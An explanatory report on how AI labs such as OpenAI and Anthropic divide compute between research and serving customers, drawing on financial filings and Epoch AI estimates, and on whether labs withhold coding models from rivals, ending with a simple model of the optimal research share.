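# How AI labs divide their compute between research and customers, and whether they withhold coding models from rivals

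## What labs use compute for, and what withholding a model means

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Frontier labs sell the use of finished models while they develop the next ones, and they use the same specialised chips for both. The use of these chips is called compute, and it is measured in money, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Since about 2025, finished models have also taken over part of the development work, mainly by writing and running software. A lab therefore has to decide how many chips to hold back from paying customers, and whether to sell its competitors a model that speeds up its own research.

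### One pool of chips

AI labs use their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and final training runs. To test whether a change to the training recipe helps, researchers train a few small models with the change and a few without, compare them, and repeat the test on something larger if the result looks good. Such experiments are often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute. Labs also use existing models to write synthetic data, such as practice problems with worked solutions, for training the next model. The final training run, which produces the model that the lab will release, takes another large share of compute. Outsiders who talk about the cost of training a model usually mean this run alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that all three companies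 they examined spent most of their research money on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

The lab's own engineers also use coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. Customers send requests throughout the week.

Everything in that list is research compute except the customers' requests, which are serving compute. The distinction depends on whom the work is for, and the chips may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases. Running a model to get output from it is called inference, and a coding agent needs inference whether its user is an employee or a subscriber. Generating synthetic data is also inference, as is much of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. So "inference" doesn't mean the same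 thing as "serving customers", although people often use it that way. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) projected that in 2027 a leading lab would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers themselves and 35% for their experiments. This is only a forecast, but it makes sense that an agent that helps with research would also create demand for more experiments.

Research and customers compete for compute because a lab's supply is fixed in the short run. OpenAI's chips were split roughly equally between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab can rent more, but it often has to commit to capacity before it knows what demand will be, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. OpenAI ran into the limit in March 2025, when a new image generator went viral. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company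 had moved "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", in a video that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported. OpenAI also dropped its video model Sora, partly to save chips, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). A single unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand.

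Research teams also compete with each other for chips. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI teams got compute budgets at quarterly meetings and could request extra "flex" capacity in between. Its sources said managers routinely turned down such requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future systems. Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute.

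Chips seem to move very easily between research jobs, judging by one episode in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop. These figures cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. There is at least one obstacle to moving chips from serving customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres, and a lab may be unable to reassign those chips to its researchers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that whether this capacity is counted could change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

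### What a coding agent does for a researcher, and for a rival

AI research involves a lot of ordinary software work. Somebody has to write the code for an experiment, launch it on thousands of chips, notice when it crashes, and find out why. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days. This kind of task is typical, though a company picks its best stories for such a report.

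OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably too, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So researchers still choose the questions, and agents do much of the work of answering them. The Information reported that OpenAI has concentrated so heavily on coding partly because it wants to automate researchers' tasks.

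The usual measure of the benefit is uplift: how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. When AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, the process is recursive self-improvement. (Anthropic keeps the term for a stricter case, a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says that it has not got there.)

The engineer didn't need to work for the company that made the model to get help with that crashed upgrade. Training jobs crash at every lab, and if the model is on sale, a competitor's engineer can use it on their own cluster and get the same two-hour fix. OpenAI values its own staff's usage at what an outside customer would pay, which was more than $600 a day for the median researcher in mid-August 2026, so a rival could buy the same usage for that amount.

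An outside customer may not get quite the same help from a model as the lab's own employees. Employees may have a newer model than the one on sale, one without customer restrictions, or more usage than customers are allowed. *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, lists these differences and adds that a lab can tune a model for its internal tasks, though its author doubts that such tuning matters much.

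### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Ladder-pulling means withholding a model from rivals to slow their research while using it to advance one's own. If the lab's own staff don't use the model either, withholding it may disappoint customers but gives the lab no research advantage over anyone.

Several ordinary decisions look much like withholding a model when seen from outside the lab. The most common is delaying a release. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use the model, and the release gap is the time from the first internal deployment to general release. Some gap is unavoidable. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company for safety tests, evaluation and refinement, and they approve of this. The delay is not always the lab's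 choice. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (June 2026) raised the prospect of a government-imposed speed limit on American labs.

Limiting a model to chosen partners is different, because some outsiders do get it. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* quotes Anthropic as saying of the programme that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. That is a reason to choose a power company over a university and is unrelated to who competes with Anthropic, but a rival lab outside the programme still goes without the model.

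A lab can also refuse to sell to one customer while selling to everyone else. *AI Neutrality* (2026) cites Anthropic's move to cut off xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Anthropic's models through the code editor Cursor. A lab that cuts off a rival can reasonably be suspected of trying to slow the rival's engineers, who can use the model for work such as fixing training jobs. It might also be trying to prevent distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the outputs, and that motive has to be ruled out before the suspicion is confirmed. A lab that blocks a customer to stop distillation is protecting its model from being copied and may not care whether the customer's engineers work faster.

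Finally, a lab can sell the model to everyone, including rivals, but make it refuse a particular kind of work. Anthropic applied such safeguards to AI research in Fable 5, its general release of June 2026. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Unlike a ban on one company, a restriction on a kind of work also affects academics and safety researchers who compete with no one.

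Each of these acts is ladder-pulling only if the lab means to slow its rivals, or if the rivals do slow down while the lab keeps the benefit. Intent is hard to establish, since a lab that wanted to hold competitors back and a lab that feared misuse would probably publish much the same explanation. Effect is easier to reason about, but it depends on what the rival would use instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes twelve months without AI and eight with the withheld model, an uplift of 1.5. A rival whose own model gives an uplift of 1.4 needs about 8.6 months, a delay of two and a half weeks. A rival whose model gives only 1.1 needs almost eleven months. The same refusal can barely affect one competitor and take away a good part of another's lead, where lead means the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

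A lab can therefore withhold a model to hold back a rival and fail, because the rival has an equally good tool of its own or can buy one from a third company. A lab can also slow its rivals unintentionally, by restricting a model for security reasons while its own staff keep using it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules make it harder for competitors to release models. This would also favour the leading labs, but it differs from ladder-pulling because it restricts what rivals may publish rather than what they can use.

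### Where the idea and the phrase come from

The idea of withholding models began as an answer to a short post by Parker Whitfill on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from early 2025. Whitfill questioned the common claim that recursive self-improvement would lock in the leader's advantage. If OpenAI trained GPT-6, which trained GPT-7, which trained GPT-8, he wrote, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and be ahead without having paid for the steps in between. He asked whether anyone had explained how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically. The replies proposed that OpenAI would keep its best models internal and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders could run. One reply added that theft of the model could undo the lead anyway.

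*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, another 2025 forum post, made the same guess from the lab's perspective, that companies would use their strongest systems for their own research and perhaps keep selling less capable ones for revenue. Its author admitted that investors who want to see users and revenue create pressure against this.

Delaney and Acharya brought the argument to a wider audience on August 28, 2025. Their essay was mostly about theft and sabotage of unreleased models, but they put the commercial motive in one question: "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" They pointed to a coding assistant that Google keeps for its own engineers. This is a weak example because Google trained the assistant on proprietary data, which would be a reason to keep it private even without rivals. Delaney and Acharya argued from incentives and gave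 no case of a lab withholding a model to slow a competitor.

The term "model access gap" was in use by the summer of 2026. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) used it for the difference between what a lab's employees can use and what outsiders can. The outsiders were safety researchers and auditors, not competing labs.

The ladder metaphor comes from *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Big Technology. It argued that a lab with a narrow lead may do best to "pull up the ladder" and use its best models to build products that competitors cannot match. The lab in this scenario withholds a model to win customers, not to speed up AI research, but doing so would also deprive rival researchers of the model. Big Technology called the scenario unlikely and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed it that week, saying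 he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands.

An incentive and a denial are not enough to judge whether ladder-pulling matters. We also need to know how the labs divide their compute between research and customers, whether losing access to a competitor's coding model would slow a rival by more than a few weeks, and whether any lab has engaged in ladder-pulling.

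## How much compute goes to research

OpenAI spent about half of its compute money on research in 2025, and Anthropic spent roughly two thirds in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's share from press reports about the company's finances. Anthropic's share comes from its S-1, the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated the research figure by subtracting the amount spent on customers from the total compute bill.

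The table also includes MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, because they had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The share in each row is research compute divided by total compute.

| Company and period | Research compute | Total compute | Research share | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $7bn | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% | Epoch AI |
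| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | $16.3bn | 8 ÷ 16.3 = 49% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | at least $1.20bn | $2.33bn | 1.20 ÷ 2.33 = 52% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1bn | $6.8bn | 4.1 ÷ 6.8 = 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.93bn | $8.95bn | 5.93 ÷ 8.95 = 66% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $180m | 142 ÷ 180 = 79% | Epoch AI |
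| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $192m | 183 ÷ 192 = 95% | Epoch AI |

### OpenAI in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year and that journalists later saw. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortized costs are spread over several years' accounts, so OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research, which brought the research figure to $5 billion. Rounding inference up to $2 billion gives a total of $7 billion, of which research is 71%. Without the rounding,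 the share is 74%.

The guess about amortisation has little effect on research's share. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, research took $6 billion of $7.8 billion, or 77%. If we leave the $1 billion unchanged, research took $4 billion of $5.8 billion, or 69%.

A bigger concern is that the documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* has since published OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024. OpenAI booked $2.65 billion as cost of revenue, which is what it spent to deliver its products, and $7.81 billion as research and development. Even if the entire cost of revenue went to inference, research would still have taken $5 billion of the $7.65 billion spent on compute, or 65%. The research and development total is also large enough to cover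 $5 billion of compute as well as salaries.

Epoch AI left out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft licensed the models for its Copilot products and Azure cloud service, and it paid for that inference itself. The cost was probably significant, though it may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill of $1.8 billion. If the two were equal, including Microsoft's chips would lower the research share from 74% to 58%. OpenAI couldn't have given those chips to its researchers, so they are irrelevant to how it divided the chips it controlled. But they should be included when estimating how much of all the computing done with OpenAI's models was for research.

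Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, out of a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The research share fell from over 70% to about half in one year. Research spending rose by 60%, but inference spending grew much faster, from $1.8 billion to about $8.3 billion.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest that half may be too low. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, TechSpot reported. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists the other payments to Microsoft: $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $527 million under sales and marketing, for a total of $17.2 billion. Research accounts for 62% of that total. If these payments bought only compute, OpenAI spent more on research compute at Microsoft alone than the $8 billion Epoch AI estimated for all its suppliers, and more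 at Microsoft in total than its whole reported cloud bill, so the two sets of numbers can't both be right. But some of the money may have paid for other things, and OpenAI also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, which it may divide differently between research and customers. A share anywhere between 49% and 62% seems defensible for 2025.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). There is apparently no figure for how much of this will go to research. If half does, OpenAI's researchers will use $25 billion of compute, more than the entire company used in 2025. Even if their share fell to a quarter, they would have $12.5 billion, well above the $8 billion spent on research compute last year.

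### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of revenue and up to $640 million for people who use Claude without paying, which leaves $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about $1.2 billion ($2.33 billion minus $1.02 billion and $119 million). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the same compute and infrastructure totals for both periods, so those seem reliable. The amounts for free users and for research are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

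The research shares in the table are marked "at least" because companies usually include some things other than compute in cost of revenue, such as payment fees and customer support. Any money Anthropic spent on those didn't go to chips for customers, so the remainder for research must be larger. Tom's Hardware also used the highest plausible figure for the cost of free access. If free users cost nothing, the research share would be 73% for early 2026 and 56% for early 2025.

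However, the remaining $5.93 billion isn't all research. It includes compute used when Anthropic's lawyers or salespeople use Claude, which isn't work on developing models. Anthropic doesn't say how large this use is. To bring the research share down to half, it would have to come to about $1.45 billion in six months, or 61% of what Anthropic spent on all its paying customers. It's hard to believe that one company's office work would use that much.

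Two sources for 2025 as a whole roughly agree. Epoch AI made its estimate before the prospectus existed, using reporting by The Information. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training and to earn a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so serving customers would take the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. That gives a research share of 60%. Reuters later saw a draft of the prospectus and reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings* that the total for the year was $7.33 billion, about half a billion more than those two amounts combined. The research share was 63% if all the extra money went to research and 56% if none of it did. Both figures lie between the 52% of early 2025 and the 66% of early 2026, as one would expect if the share was climbing steadily.

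### Where the figures mislead

OpenAI and Anthropic account for their cloud partners differently, which makes the two companies look more alike than they are. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude, and counts all the sales as its own revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's OpenAI products and didn't pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it gets no share of that revenue. A fair comparison has to include these chips for both companies or leave them out for both.

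Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research shares on a common basis. By the companies' own accounting, research used 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and 49% of OpenAI's, a gap of 11 points. Anthropic's total includes cloud partners' sales of Claude, which used roughly 10% of its compute, while OpenAI's excludes Microsoft's inference, which might have added as much as a quarter. Excluding the cloud partners' sales raises Anthropic's share to 67%, against 49% for OpenAI. Including Microsoft's inference at the upper estimate instead lowers OpenAI's share to about 39%, against 60% for Anthropic. With either adjustment, the gap is around 20 points.

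Epoch AI's split of OpenAI's 2025 budget implies that the company spent about $8.3 billion on inference, but its entire cost of revenue that year was $7.5 billion, according to TechSpot. If Epoch AI is right, some inference spending must be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. The obvious candidate is the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which a company can classify as marketing. Treating cost of revenue as the full cost of inference would then wrongly count free users' chats as research.

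Coding agents also blur the line between research and customer compute. An employee might use an agent to make the serving software cheaper to run, which helps current customers as well as the next model. As agents do more of the labs' work, more compute will be hard to classify in this way, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports it separately.

The research share also includes safety research. A team that tests whether a model deceives its users needs chips for training and inference, just like a team that works on improving the model's mathematics. So a research share of 66% doesn't mean that 66% of the chips were used to make models more capable. None of these accounts lists safety research separately.

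Finally, all of these shares are in dollars, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, but its capacity at the end of that year, measured in electrical power, was about three quarters of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo to investors that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI may have been wrong about its rival. Anthropic may also have added most of its chips late in the year, or it may pay less per chip because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own designs instead of Nvidia's.

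A single company can also pay different prices for compute. When demand exceeds its reserved capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. If that compute mostly serves customers at busy times, customers' share of chip-hours is even smaller than their share of compute spending.

### What the research money buys

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs in 2024, out of $5 billion on research compute. The $500 million was 7% of its total compute spending.

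Denain and Wu got the amounts for research from company documents, but they had to estimate the cost of the training runs. They divided the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model by the number a chip completes in an hour. The hourly number is the chip's theoretical peak times its utilisation, the fraction of the peak that it reaches in practice. They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of between $1.50 and $3. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 25% of that, would need about 11 million hours for the lower number. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $22 million. For the higher number, it would cost about $112 million.

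GPT-4.5 cost much more, and its cost is much less certain. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of computing operations, so it based its cost estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The run cost about $130 million if the cluster size, duration and price are all at the bottom of their ranges, and $1.2 billion, or almost a quarter of OpenAI's research compute for the year, if they are all at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that the estimated share of 9.6% should be read as "probably about a tenth".

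MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's central estimate for its final run is $18 million, about 40% of what MiniMax spent on final runs, but the cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu removed the video models' final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove the video research from the denominator.

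Chips used for experiments also sit idle between runs, and jobs fail and need debugging, while engineers keep the chips in a final training run as busy as they can. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If we counted operations instead of money, final runs would make up more than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, but Denain and Wu don't say how much more.

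Denain and Wu also examined whether companies that are catching up use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. A company at the frontier has to find out by experiment which ideas work. Followers should need fewer experiments because they can read the publications, study the leader's models or train on their outputs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which can reduce the need for experiments. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the question.

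About 10% of research money goes to final training runs, and the rest goes to other work that requires writing code. This split matters to the question of whether labs withhold coding models because it gives a coding agent more to do. If final runs took most of the money, an agent would have little to do besides monitor a few enormous jobs.

### Google, Meta and xAI

No comparable breakdown exists for the other large American developers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are parts of companies with many other uses for AI chips. Existing estimates cover how much compute each lab gets from its parent, but not how the lab divides it between research and serving customers.

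Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips that Google rents to outsiders and chips that run Gemini, its own model, for business customers. The other half includes DeepMind's research, Gemini for consumers, and the systems that choose advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that 46% of Google's working chips were being used for DeepMind, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. That estimate is difficult to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because together they leave only about a tenth for search, advertising, translation and Gemini for consumers.

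Alphabet also reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of about one million H100 chips for research at the end of 2025. Its central estimate for all of DeepMind's compute is 1.58 million, which would put research at 63% of the total. I would leave this share out of the table because the total could be as low as 1.0 million or as high as 2.5 million, so research could be nearly all of it or only 40%.

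Meta has a similar problem with its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of its AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier division, had about half of Meta's compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 33% to 80%, and calls this assumption "vibe-sy". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the division "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but the division's total compute can't be worked out from this without the number of researchers.

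The total compute of xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, is clearer than Google's or Meta's because nearly all of its chips are in two large data centres near Memphis, but the split between research and customers is still unknown. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs for AI grew by $1.44 billion under research and by $412 million under cost of revenue in 2025. Research accounts for 78% of that increase. But SpaceX reports the depreciation of the chips separately, and its AI business includes the social network X, so 78% isn't the share of xAI's compute that goes to research. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of one Memphis data centre and part of the other for $1.25 billion a month to Anthropic, an xAI competitor, which now uses those chips for research and to serve customers.

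### When "about half" is right

Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and about half of Anthropic's in the first half of that year. The share is higher for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026, and much higher for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had few customers to serve. OpenAI's 2025 share would be less than half if Microsoft's inference were counted.

As OpenAI gained customers, the share of its compute that went to research fell. At Anthropic the share rose, even though revenue grew fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The cost of serving Anthropic's paying customers grew only 2.3 times. If it had grown as fast as revenue, it would have reached $14.3 billion, far more than the company's whole compute bill. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar of serving costs, up from $1.14 a year earlier, so it could put most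 of its additional compute spending into other uses. Of the $6.62 billion it added between the two half-years, about 71% went to research and internal use, 21% to paying customers and 8% to free users.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill for a quarter is largely fixed before anyone knows how many customers there will be, so when demand surges, revenue rises while the bill stays mostly the same. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. It was also Anthropic's first quarter with an operating profit, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

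More efficient software, higher prices or a shift towards customers who pay more per request could explain why each dollar spent on serving brought in six times as much revenue. Buying ahead doesn't explain the increase, and Anthropic's published totals don't separate the other causes. A shortage of compute probably helped too. Anthropic says in the prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and Tom's Hardware infers that the shortage held serving costs down. If so, the serving share was low partly because Anthropic couldn't or wouldn't give customers more chips. Despite the shortage, it used about two thirds of its compute for research and internal work.

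OpenAI had less room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025 and earned $6 billion, which is 67 cents of inference per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about 19 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026, even counting free users. The periods differ, and Epoch AI got the $4 billion by dividing a yearly estimate in proportion to revenue, but the gap is large enough that even a sizable error would not close it. A lab that spends 67 cents on inference for every dollar of sales has to use a large part of its chips for customers to keep its revenue.

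The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research may change again soon. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered that rate disappointing after the previous quarter. Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. If customers don't use all the new chips, researchers could use the rest, so weak demand could raise the research share.

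## Why a lab might give half its compute to research

Chips that serve customers earn money today, while chips that run experiments don't. But if the experiments lead to a better model, customers will pay more for its work, so every chip that later serves it is worth more. A lab that used all its chips for research would have no income, and one that did no research would soon be selling an outdated model. Many splits would avoid both problems, and it isn't obvious why the research shares measured at OpenAI and Anthropic run from 49% to 71% rather than being 20% or 90%.

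### Amodei's account of lab economics

In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how AI labs would ever make a profit. Amodei answered with round numbers that he called "stylized facts". In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion.

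Amodei said half isn't exactly Anthropic's target and that the share will probably vary over time. He claimed only that a lab should use a substantial fraction of its compute for research, "not 5%, not 95%". Without revenue, a lab couldn't raise money or sign contracts for next year's chips, and if it never trained another model, it would fall behind and lose its customers.

Amodei's reason for stopping well short of 95% is that research has logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of compute brings roughly the same improvement. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% would give researchers only 1.4 times as much compute. He thinks the lab might do better to spend that $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

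The lab in this example doesn't fully control the split, because it has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows what demand will be. If demand is higher than expected, the lab moves chips from research to serving customers, and profit rises. If demand is lower, researchers get the spare chips and the lab may lose money. So Amodei sees a lab's profit or loss in a given year as largely the result of errors in forecasting demand.

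His example has a break-even point that he didn't work out. Each dollar of serving compute brings in three dollars, so the lab can pay its $100 billion bill if customers use at least $33 billion of compute. That leaves up to 67% for research. More generally, if each dollar of serving compute brings in *m* dollars, a lab with research share *s* covers its compute bill when

m(1 − s) > 1, or s < 1 − 1/m.

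The right-hand side is the gross margin on serving, the fraction of revenue left after paying for the serving compute. This rule is behind Amodei's remark that the industry's economics are sound as long as the research share stays below the gross margin.

Anthropic satisfied this rule in the first half of 2026 but still lost money. Its gross margin was about 85%, its research share was about 66%, and all its compute cost 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It made an operating loss of $693 million because it also had about $8 billion of other costs, such as salaries, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude. A year earlier, it was far from satisfying the rule, with a gross margin of 12% and compute costs of twice its revenue.

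The evidence is mixed for Amodei's claim that demand determines the split. OpenAI's research share fell in 2025 as its customers used more compute, which fits his claim. But Anthropic's research share rose in 2026 even though demand was surging and the company was short of capacity for customers, so demand can't be the whole explanation. In his example, a dollar of serving compute always brings in three dollars, whereas Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute grew sixfold in a year. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how the company divides it.

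Patel objected that Amodei was treating 50% as a constant. He argued that if more research means faster progress, a lab should spend more than half its compute on research and forgo the profit. He also thought returns could diminish and still be very high if the product was a machine as capable as a genius. Amodei replied that he meant diminishing returns beyond the first $50 billion a year. They disagree about how much more valuable the next improvement would make the product.

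### A simple model of the split

The following model is an original illustration, and no lab is known to use it. Let *s* be the share of compute that goes to research, so that 1 − *s* goes to customers. Suppose that the value of each serving chip is proportional to *s* raised to the power β. The total value of serving is then

V(s) = (1 − s) · s^β.

The exponent β measures how strongly research raises the value of serving. A 1% increase in research makes each serving chip about β% more valuable. Doubling research raises a serving chip's value by 41% if β is 0.5, doubles it if β is 1, and quadruples it if β is 2.

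To find the best share, set the derivative of V to zero. This gives β(1 − s) = s, so

s* = β / (1 + β).

The best share is one third for β = 0.5, one half for β = 1 and two thirds for β = 2.

Amodei's logarithmic returns are compatible with any of these values of β. Suppose that a model gets one step better each time the lab doubles its research compute, and that customers pay a fixed percentage more for each step. The value of a serving chip then rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling, which is what s^β describes. If a step adds 41% to what customers will pay, β is 0.5; if it adds 100%, β is 1. So diminishing returns in capability don't settle the argument between Amodei and Patel, because customers might pay a lot for a small improvement. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% gives researchers 1.4 times the compute and takes away 40% of the serving chips. In this model, that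 is worth doing only if β is above 1.5.

The table shows how much value a lab loses by choosing a share other than the best one.

| Research share | Loss if β = 0.5 | Loss if β = 1 | Loss if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 1% | 16% | 57% |
| 40% | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| 50% | 8% | 0% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| 70% | 35% | 16% | 1% |

A lab loses little if its research share is close to the best one. If β is 1, a lab that chooses 40% instead of 50% loses only 4%. Managers would still care, since 4% of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026 is nearly $2 billion a year. But outsiders can't measure β anywhere near precisely enough to say whether a lab at 40% or 60% has made a mistake. Nor can they say whether a law requiring a lab to keep a minimum share of compute for customers would cost it little or, if β is high, a great deal.

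The small losses also give a lab a reason to choose roughly half when it doesn't know β. If it thinks β could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, a research share of about 53% minimises its worst-case loss, at 11%. A lab could therefore end up near half without knowing β, just as easily as by careful optimisation.

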